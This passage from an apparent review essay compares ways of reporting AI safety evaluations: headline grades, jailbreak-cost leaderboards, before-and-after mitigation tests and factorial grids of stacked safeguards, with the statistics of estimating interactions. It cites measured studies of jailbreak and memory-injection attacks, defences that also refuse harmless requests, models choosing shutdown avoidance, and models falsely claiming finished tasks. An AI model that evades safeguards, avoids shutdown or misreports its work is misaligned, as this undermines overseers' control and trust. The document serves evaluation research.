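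Gringras wants separate results for each configuration, while Neumann and Singh propose research on tracing data between components and on testing systems under varying configurations. None of them asks for an ablation grid of safeguards, so the case for one is a reconstruction from their arguments. If components can amplify, dampen or nullify one another's effects, a developer has to test combinations to learn which safeguard is responsible for a result. Neumann and Singh make such interactions plausible but don't measure their size.

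They also acknowledge that openness has risks. Publishing a safety-related system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can help attackers write a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards. If a table showed that one filter stops nearly everything, attackers would know to concentrate on that filter. Neumann and Singh suggest selective disclosure, which would presumably mean showing some of the grid only to auditors or regulators.

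### Report one result for the assembled system

The most explicit case for a headline score comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of AI classifiers judges whether each response violates the benchmark's standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the single top-level grade is for nontechnical users deciding whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, said the grades should be "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". The paper on the previous version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), cites film ratings, the EU energy label and food labels,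 and says that for companies that build on a model, "A better score should mean a safer model."

MLCommons grades a system by comparing the percentage of its responses that violate the standard with the percentage for a reference system. To set the reference, it takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores. MLCommons still uses five grades. The last column below shows what each grade would mean if the reference had a violation rate of 2%, a number invented for this example.

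| Grade | Rule | Violation rate with a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the standard | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

The three invented chatbots with two safeguards all have an unsafe-response rate of 5%, so they would all get "Fair". The grade also depends on other companies' models. A chatbot with a rate of 2.9% would drop from "Good" to "Fair" if the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard.

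AILuminate breaks its results down by hazard, but not by component. The hazard grades let experts see a system's strengths and weaknesses, and AILuminate may add breakdowns by type of user and jailbreak technique. But it grades the system as a whole, and it advises anyone who runs an open model to use the complete system, including any safety filters that come with the model.

Testing the whole system makes sense if the public can't use its parts separately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a score for Claude Fable 5 without its safeguards describes a version the public can't reach. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, for a composite of 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.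 The composite is a fair estimate of what a customer would get if their tasks trigger the safeguards about as often.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attackers. It ranks four models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

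FAR.AI wants a common measure because developers usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which doesn't show how it compares with competitors. An attacker who fails against one model can also try another, so everyone's security depends partly on the weakest model available. With a common measure, governments could write a minimum standard into their procurement rules. FAR.AI warns that a high price doesn't mean a model is secure, since it tested only some of the possible attacks and an expert could find many more. The single price also leaves out differences between domains. The $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain tested, but an attacker interested only in cyber attacks could have found one for $24.

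Another argument for a headline score is that a release decision needs a rule, and long reports can lack one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological risk without making clear what result would have crossed its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology and doesn't ask for a single score. Still, a score with a published cut-off would let outsiders know in advance what counts as failing.

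Defenders of headline scores could add that a large table invites selective reading, though neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI makes this argument in these publications. Ten on-off components have 45 pairwise interactions. If none of them is real and an evaluator tests each independently at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks real is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. A developer could then quote the flattering results and a critic the alarming ones. One remedy, suggested by Gringras's practice, is to register predictions and an analysis plan before collecting data. Three of Gringras's five directional predictions were wrong, and registering them prevented them from being quietly revised afterwards.

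A single grade can also mislead. AILuminate's classifiers are more likely to label a safe response unsafe than an unsafe one safe, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades. Yet MLCommons lets vendors advertise only the top-level grade, provided they include details such as the system's name, the language, the benchmark version and the date. A buyer could therefore see "Good" without learning that "Fair" was also within the margin of error.

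System cards, the long documents that developers publish with new models, also contain headline results. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, a summary of automated tests. In the detailed results, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic published both the summary and the details, so the card is not an argument for publishing a headline score alone.

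### Report a few contrasts chosen for the claim

A year before the leaderboard, FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asked developers for both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Pre-mitigation tests measure a model's dangerous capabilities before the developer adds safeguards. They indicate how much harm the model could do if someone steals it, trains the safeguards away or finds a new jailbreak. Post-mitigation tests measure whether the safeguards work, including under attack.

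Bowen and colleagues argue that either set alone can mislead. A model may appear safe only because it doesn't know enough chemistry to be dangerous, and then nobody learns whether its safeguards could handle a more capable successor. A model's safeguards may also look strong when nobody knows how much harm would follow if they failed.

They demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

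| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o if a report gives only its knowledge score, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if the report gives only its compliance score. Reporting both scores shows that o1's safety depends heavily on its refusals, so OpenAI would have to keep the model's weights secure. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds they used to sort the models were arbitrary. The two scores also measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the effect of the safeguards.

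A developer could instead run the same test before and after adding the safeguards. Even that fills only two cells of an ablation grid, the one with no safeguards and the one with all of them, and those two results aren't enough to tell the three invented chatbots apart.

| Invented unsafe-response rates | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Before and after both safeguards | 20% → 5% | 20% → 5% | 20% → 5% |
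| Output filter only | 10% | 5% | 20% |

But suppose the developer claims that the output filter will keep the chatbot safe if attackers defeat its refusal training. One more test, with only the filter running, is enough to check that. The claim is true in case 2 and false in case 3. In case 1, it depends on whether 10% is acceptable. The general argument for choosing comparisons to fit the developer's claims is a reconstruction, since Bowen and colleagues argue specifically for comparing results before and after mitigations. The approach is attractive because a developer with ten safeguards and three claims might need to test only a handful of the 1,024 cells.

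Developers have moved in this direction since Bowen and colleagues surveyed them in July 2025. At that time, OpenAI had published both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1, Anthropic only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek no safety evaluation for R1. By February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated prompt-injection results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards, as VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The value of the safeguards therefore depends on where a customer plans to use the model.

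The September card contains similar contrasts. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In June, it had reported that updates to that prompt largely dealt with Mythos 5's weaknesses in areas including child safety. A company that builds on the model with its own prompt can't assume it gets the same protection. Anthropic also published some capability scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, paddo notes a 5.1-point gap. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, even though the tasks didn't involve cyber attacks.

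For other evaluations in that card, Anthropic tested either Fable or Mythos, depending on the context, and stated which. Readers then know which cell a result comes from, but not what the safeguards changed. The meaning of "without safeguards" also varies. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", later describes it as having "no safeguards", and also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, so comparisons between these versions will also need to specify which safeguards each one has.

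OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals. The system also includes classifiers and later detection of misuse, and the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 8.5% they would stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. That caution matters especially for a short list of contrasts between models, which will leave out most settings.

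Even MLCommons now reports a contrast in its draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety under normal conditions and under attack. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. Buyers can't yet use these results to choose a product, because *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* omits the systems' names.

Developers may choose contrasts that make them look good, but stating the claims first makes this harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and examines each one before giving an overall assessment. A critic can then ask whether the evidence tests each claim, although Anthropic still decides which claims to include.

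Contrasts can also be used in a decision rule. Cisco (2026) suggests that organisations publish attack success rates by attack family for every model release, hold back a deployment if results get worse on the most important attack procedures and content types, and manually review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points between testing regimes. A release rule therefore doesn't require a single number, which weakens one of the main arguments for a headline score.

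### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on how large the interactions between safeguards are. If they are small, a developer can predict the effect of an untested combination by adding up the safeguards' separate effects, so a few contrasts would be enough. If they are as large as in the CMA-ES grid, such predictions would often be wrong. AILuminate's grades can't show how large they are, because MLCommons grades each system as it comes, without switching its safeguards on and off.

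The amount of testing required is also disputed. AILuminate's official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. Running all of them on every combination of five on-off safeguards would mean generating and judging 384,000 responses, though a fractional design or a smaller sample would need fewer. Safer systems need larger samples because violations are rarer. At the 0.1% violation rate that MLCommons requires for "Excellent", 12,000 responses would contain only about 12 violations, too few to show reliably how two safeguards interact.

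The positions also differ on whether anyone can vary an AI system's components separately. Neumann and Singh, borrowing a comparison from earlier work, say that some supply chains are like a salad, from which you can remove an ingredient, while AI supply chains are often more like a blended soup. Blending supports their argument because it makes interactions between components matter more, but it also makes those interactions harder to estimate by switching components off. An output filter is easy to remove, but removing refusal training requires another version of the model. Outside testers usually don't have one, which is why Bowen and colleagues had to use a substitute test and want governments to have access to models without mitigations.

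Finally, people disagree about whether the extra results would change a decision. A regulator that permits any chatbot with an unsafe-response rate below 10% would approve all three invented chatbots, with or without the grid. The grid would help their developers decide, for example, whether to keep the output filter. Buyers can rarely change the components, so the grid is usually less useful to them, unless they plan to put the model into their own system.

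## Whether safeguards and training choices add up

Papers on AI safeguards use "interaction" to mean either a factorial interaction, where one safeguard's effect depends on whether another is on, or a side effect, where a defence against one risk changes another risk. An example of a side effect is when training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it leak more personal data. Measuring a side effect takes only two cells, with and without the defence, so a paper that reports many "interactions" may contain no factorial ones.

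### When two safeguards miss the same request

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often they fail together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If a share p₁ of harmful requests succeeds against one safeguard and a share p₂ succeeds against another, the share that succeeds against both is

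p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. If they fail independently, ρ is 0 and only the product is left.

Suppose 20% of requests succeed against each safeguard. With ρ = 0, 4% succeed against both. With ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 16% = 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate this rate by a factor of three, though the second safeguard would still stop two fifths of the requests the first one missed. With ρ = 1, the safeguards miss the same requests, so the total is 20% and one safeguard is redundant.

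A positive correlation doesn't prove that two safeguards share a weakness. In case 1 of the invented chatbots, each safeguard halves the unsafe-response rate whether or not the other is on, yet the formula gives ρ = 0.44 across all requests. This happens because 80% of the requests draw no unsafe response even without safeguards, so neither safeguard has any failures on that 80%. A tester therefore has to know how much correlation would appear with no safeguards.

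### Seven safeguards, most of them idle

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured that baseline in a test of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that they chose because attacks on it often succeed. An automated attacker that adapted to each safeguard tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours in three runs. They also sent the model 100 harmless requests and counted how many it failed to answer.

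| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | A second model classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from the model's internal activity | 73% | 26% |
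| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Works like the other probe, at an earlier layer | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |

Only the guard model and the aggregator reduced attack success by more than the margin of error, and the aggregator's effect was small. The refusal-priming prompt caused more lost answers than any other safeguard and did not measurably reduce this attacker's success.

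Safeguards can "fail together" in three senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each. Two safeguards can fail on the same behaviours, when the attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard. They can fail on the same inputs, when both see an identical prompt, which is the case the formula describes. Or the assembled stack can fail when the attacker works against all of it at once. A pair can do badly on the first measure but well on the second. If an attacker can get every behaviour past either safeguard, but only with prompts the other would catch, the pair is strong even though each safeguard looks weak.

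On the first measure, two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, the average of three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above 0.620, the highest by 0.026, which is well within the noise. The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, because a safeguard that blocks nearly everything leaves little to correlate. No pair was distinguishable from two runs against an undefended model.

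Much of the correlation arose because some behaviours are easy to obtain from Vicuna and others are hard, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this, 71% of the association among the 15 pairs disappeared. They conclude that their experiment can't attribute the shared failures to particular pairs, not that the safeguards are independent.

The second measure sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's answers unchanged. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that they share a blind spot. Two more safeguards passed on Vicuna's answers for at least 770 of the 800 prompts. Both safeguards changed the model's output appreciably in only three of the 21 pairs, so the study provides limited evidence about how two effective safeguards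 would combine.

### The assembled stack

Attack success was about 2% with all seven safeguards and 3% with the guard model alone, too close to tell apart. Testing the full stack therefore couldn't show whether the other six safeguards helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked those six together without the guard model.

They predicted the stack's result by counting the behaviours that the attacker had obtained against all six safeguards when each was tested separately. This predicted a rate of 47%, but the measured rate was 57%. The best single safeguard allowed 65%. Four pairs of safeguards showed gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points in the same direction. They conclude that predictions from separate tests make a stack look safer than it is, and attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards.

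That explanation is doubtful for attack success, because the prediction is itself biased. The attack involves chance, so it can fail on a behaviour in one run by luck, and the method counts that failure as an effect of the safeguard. Two runs with no safeguard each succeed on 74% of behaviours and correlate at 0.62, so both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%. The method would therefore predict that combining two safeguards with no effect cuts attack success by 7 points. That is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, and with six members there are more chances for the attack to fail by luck.

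Starting from 74% and adding each safeguard's separate effect gives 64%, and multiplying the ratios gives the same figure. The measured result was lower, at 57%, so by the usual definition of an interaction the six safeguards did slightly better together than their separate effects predict. Each of those effects has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference may not be real.

The evidence from harmless requests is much stronger. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83 in all three runs, including 23 that every safeguard had let through separately. No attacker had searched for lucky prompts. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the false-refusal rate was 90% in the separate tests and 99.5% for the stack.

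Whether 83% is higher or lower than expected from the separate safeguards depends on the scale. Adding their separate increases in refusals gives an expected refusal rate of 94%, while multiplying the shares of requests that each leaves answered implies a rate of 68%. The 23 extra requests don't depend on the scale, because the stack would have answered them if each safeguard blocked only what it blocks alone.

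Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator can together cause refusals that neither causes alone, because both change how the model generates its answer. This is plausible, and the guard model is mostly not responsible, since the stack still refused 82% without it. However, they didn't test any smaller combinations on harmless requests, so we don't know which pair causes the refusals. A developer would need those results to fix the stack.

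The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attacker. The first automated attacker succeeded 3% of the time, while a second, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. A grid built from the first attacker's results would have made every other safeguard look unnecessary.

### Two smaller stacks

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how much an AI agent's performance in ordinary use suffers when four defences against text planted in its memory are stacked. The agent held ordinary conversations and then answered 255 questions about them, with three runs per version. Bhowmik tested no attacks, so the results don't show how well the defences protect the agent.

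| Memory defence | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Check on where text came from | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Anomaly detector | 1.5% | +4.7 points |
| Filter on retrieved memories | 3.0% | +0.6 points |
| All four | 4.5% | +4.7 points |

The results allow an estimate of the interaction between the anomaly detector and the retrieval filter, even though the study did not test any pair of defences on its own. The first two defences never fired, so "all four" was in practice the detector plus the filter, which completes a two-by-two grid. The interaction in accuracy is 4.7 − 4.7 − 0.6 = −0.6 points, far inside the margins of error for the individual effects, which ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points. The interaction in tokens is zero, because one defence makes a call for every message and the other for every retrieved memory, regardless of what else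 is running.

Bhowmik points out that the accuracy gains aren't a benefit. The anomaly detector blocked only three messages per run, but a blocked message changes every memory that the agent stores afterwards. One of the defences that never fired still shifted accuracy by 9 points on one conversation. This kind of noise can easily produce small differences between cells, and so can a careless change of model. An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point drop from the retrieval filter, but 2.9 of those points came from running that version of the agent on a different model.

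A test would need more traffic to show whether the defences interfere with each other when they are triggered often, and it would need attacks to show whether they protect better together. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) comes closer to answering the second question. Maiorano built four simple web services that imitate an AI application and ran a security scanner against them. One had no defences, one had a filter that refuses suspicious phrases, and one had budget controls, which limit answer length, model choice and requests per second. The last had the filter and the budget controls, plus a login for the application's tools and a program that removes passwords and personal data.

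| Weaknesses found | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and leaked system prompts | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked secrets and excessive use | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The cell with only the refusal filter and the budget controls is missing. It would probably contain the 6 unprotected tools, since neither defence affects them. If so, the interaction is 6 − 25 − 6 + 40 = +15, because the budget controls also remove all 15 weaknesses that the refusal filter removes. This is the same redundancy as in case 2 of the invented chatbots.

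The redundancy came from the scanner's speed. The budget controls, which don't recognise jailbreaks, blocked the scanner because it sent too many requests at once. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 prompts slowly, the budget controls blocked none of them, while the refusal filter and the full stack each blocked 10%, so the interaction disappeared. A developer who relied on the fast test might have removed the refusal filter as unnecessary and lost the only defence that blocked any of the prompts sent slowly.

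Maiorano acknowledges that measuring interactions would require a full factorial design. The services also return canned responses, so they help show how defences can overlap but can't show how a real model would respond to the combination.

### Combining training methods

Safeguards can also be part of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove texts on the subject. They also used circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. The models formed a full two-by-two grid, with neither measure, filtering only, circuit breaking only, or both.

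| What the attacker does | Filtered data only | Circuit breaking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model | Resists | Soon fails | Resists |
| Supplies the missing information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Does both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, over ten times as many as models with only the later training step. Circuit breaking lost its effect even when the retraining had nothing to do with biology. But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, and circuit breaking helped prevent that. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best across the attacks in the study.

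O'Brien and colleagues call the two methods complementary, which is accurate but doesn't imply a factorial interaction. Against each of the first two attacks, one method provides nearly all the protection and the other adds little. The combination looks better than either method alone because the table covers more than one attack. Since neither method compensates when the other fails, an attacker who combines the two approaches defeats the combined defence. An average over the attacks would credit both methods and hide this weakness.

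O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third measure, adding documents with deliberately false information about the filtered subject. They expected this to confuse the models further, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the models learned enough about the subject's style from the documents to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. They used models of the same size. For some, they filtered most writing about AI out of the training data. For others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then trained all the models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The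 table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, in two-option questions.

| Pretraining data | Before later training | After, with no system prompt | After, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
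| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |

The first four rows are a grid of filtering and good examples. Before later training, filtering reduced misaligned choices by 13.8 points without the good examples and 5.0 points with them, an interaction of +8.8 points. As a ratio, the interaction is 0.66, which is in the opposite direction because filtering eliminated 31% of the misaligned choices without the good examples and 54% with them. On either measure, the good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, so a developer who could use only one would easily choose the good examples.

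The effect of later training also depended on the pretraining data. Later training reduced the misaligned choices of the unfiltered model by 9.8 points but increased those of the model with good examples by 4.0. Tice and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch, since the later training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the good examples dealt with deception and power-seeking. The size of the increase also depends on the prompts, which changed between the two stages. It was 3.2 points when the system prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and nearly zero with the prompt in the last column.

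Adding the bad examples raised the rate by 6.1 points before later training, but afterwards the same model scored 8.0 points below the unfiltered one, and it stayed below with all four system prompts in the study. Anyone who evaluated only the pretrained models would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The timing seems to matter, though. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the model had a rate of 44.6% after later training, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model.

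Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each recipe. Their error bars cover eight ways of phrasing the questions but not the variation between training runs, so differences of a few points, such as the 2.4 points by which filtering appears to hurt the model with good examples, aren't worth interpreting. The drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents.

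### Side effects on other risks

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) test whether a defence against one risk makes another worse. Their method, CrossRiskEval, compares a model before and after a defence on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. They applied six defences to three small models, making 18 defended models, and added 14 that other researchers had published. All the defences change the model itself, so the results don't cover output filters.

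Each defence targets one of the three categories, and Meng and colleagues looked at the six measures in the other two. Excluding cases where the original risk was close to zero left 166 comparisons. In 128 of them (77.1%), the defence significantly changed a risk it wasn't meant to affect, making it worse in 83 cases and better in 45. Defences aimed at fairness had the poorest record among the 18 models, with 22 risks worse and 8 better, while those aimed at safety improved other risks more often than not.

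At the usual 5% significance level, chance would produce about eight significant results among 166, so these side effects are clearly common. But the count doesn't show how large they are, because a relative change of 2% counts the same as one of over 200%. The significance tests compare five runs of the same two models with different random seeds, so they show only that a particular defended model differs from its original. Another model trained with the same defence might differ in another way.

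Some of the change may come from retraining itself. In four cases where a risk had increased, Meng and colleagues gave the original model a similar amount of training on school mathematics. The risk fell in two of them. It rose by 10.1% in the third, compared with 35.7% with the defence, and by 19.9% in the fourth, compared with 56.3%. Roughly a third of the increase in those last two cases could therefore come from changing the model at all.

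The choice of test also mattered. One defended version of the Mistral model showed no change when testers asked directly for private information, but leaked 60% more when they used a more determined method. A developer who ran only the direct test would have reported no side effect.

The study never put two defences in the same model, so none of its 128 results is an interaction between defences, although Meng and colleagues call all of this "cross-risk interactions". Suppose that training against harmful answers raises a model's privacy leakage from 10% to 13%. That is one component's effect on a second outcome. An interaction would show up only in a model that also had a privacy defence. A developer could learn about the 3-point increase from the study, but not whether adding the privacy defence would remove it, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

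The two questions can still be connected. Meng and colleagues looked inside the models in seven cases and found units that affect both the targeted risk and the other one, often in opposite directions. In five cases, they repeated the defence while keeping those units fixed, which reversed 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in the other risk and still met the original target. Two defences that rely on such units could well interfere with each other, but only testing a model with both would show whether they do.

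### The same safeguard on different models

CrossRiskEval tests six defences on each of three models, so it does contain another kind of interaction, between defence and model. One defence, a training method called DPO, made the smallest model's privacy judgements 28.3% worse by the study's measure but improved those of the other two models by 8.9% and 3.3%. Because the effect changes direction, no choice of scale can remove this interaction.

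Safeguards outside the model can behave the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. On an identical set of prompts for each model, the perturbation aggregator cut attack success from 76% to 54% on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 the rate was 15% without the aggregator and 17% with it.

*NRT-Bench* (2026) reports a sharper reversal on more recent models. It tests attacks on AI agents that operate a simulated control room. With other settings equal, the full set of guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 points on GPT-5.4-mini but increased it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark turns all its guardrails on or off together, so the results don't show which of them backfired on Claude. The paper also covers only two of the benchmark's four planned scenarios.

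Even large grids tend to leave out combinations of defences. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports a fully crossed experiment on attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory, with nine models, six defences and a no-defence condition, in 5,040 runs. The experiment can show how each defence works on each model, but no agent had two defences at once. Some cells later failed to reproduce because the same models and prompts gave opposite results under a different software version or server load, so an apparent interaction between a defence and a model could be due to those conditions.

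These reversals make it harder to generalize from the other results. The models that researchers trained or retrained for these studies have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and the stack of seven safeguards protected models from 2023. Frontier models are larger, and their developers use more elaborate training and probably better filters. If a defence can help one small model and harm another, its effect on a small model is weak evidence of whether it would help or harm a frontier model.

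The small-model results are evidence that components can interact, sometimes strongly, but a frontier developer can't use them to forecast the size of an interaction. The 23 extra refusals and the reversal after later training both came from components that had looked harmless or predictable when tested separately. These results are good reasons to test the combination that will ship, along with at least the versions that lack its most important safeguards. Whether the remaining cells are worth filling depends on how many tests each one needs.

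## What it costs to estimate an interaction

The number of tests each cell needs depends on how small an interaction the developer wants to detect. Every measured rate contains some chance error, and an interaction combines the errors of four rates.

### The precision of a two-by-two test

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot under all four on-off combinations of two safeguards, sending each version its own random sample of n harmful requests. If each request gets an unsafe response with probability p, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of each version's measured rate of unsafe responses is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 10% and n = 500, that is 1.3 percentage points.

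When a calculation adds or subtracts independent measurements, the squares of their standard errors add up. The main effect of safeguard A is one average of two rates minus another, so each rate has a weight of one half and contributes a quarter of its squared error:

standard error of a main effect = √(4 × ¼ × p(1 − p)/n) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interaction, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, uses all four rates at full weight:

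standard error of an interaction = √(4 × p(1 − p)/n) = 2√(p(1 − p)/n)

With the same data, the standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of a main effect. Yates's definition halves the interaction, but it also halves the standard error, so the interaction is no easier to detect.

A test has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The table shows what this means when p is 10%.

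| Requests per cell | Requests in total | Smallest detectable main effect | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 12 points | 24 points |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

A test with 50 requests per cell can detect only very large interactions. Four rates that average 10% add up to 40 points, so the interaction between them cannot exceed 40 points. For a safer system with an average unsafe-response rate (p) of 1%, a test with 500 requests per cell can detect an interaction of 2.5 points, which is 2.5 times that rate.

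These figures use the same p for all four cells, which is a simplification because safeguards are supposed to change it.

### Gelman's factor of 16

In a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman combines the doubled standard error with an assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The interaction is then only a quarter as many standard errors from zero as the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so it takes 4² = 16 times as many tests to put the interaction as many standard errors from zero as the main effect.

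A study with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction. In the test with 500 requests per cell, this power corresponds to a true main effect of 3.8 points and a true interaction of 1.9. A developer running that test would miss the interaction about 90% of the time. The estimates that did reach significance would average about 6.4 points, more than three times the true value, because only large overestimates pass the threshold.

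The multiple of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction relative to the main effect. In general, the multiple is 4 × (main effect / interaction)². The table gives this multiple, ignoring signs, for three examples from Gelman's follow-up post and two of the invented chatbots.

| Example | Effect in one setting | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Times as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
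| Gelman's usual case | 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Larger variation | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
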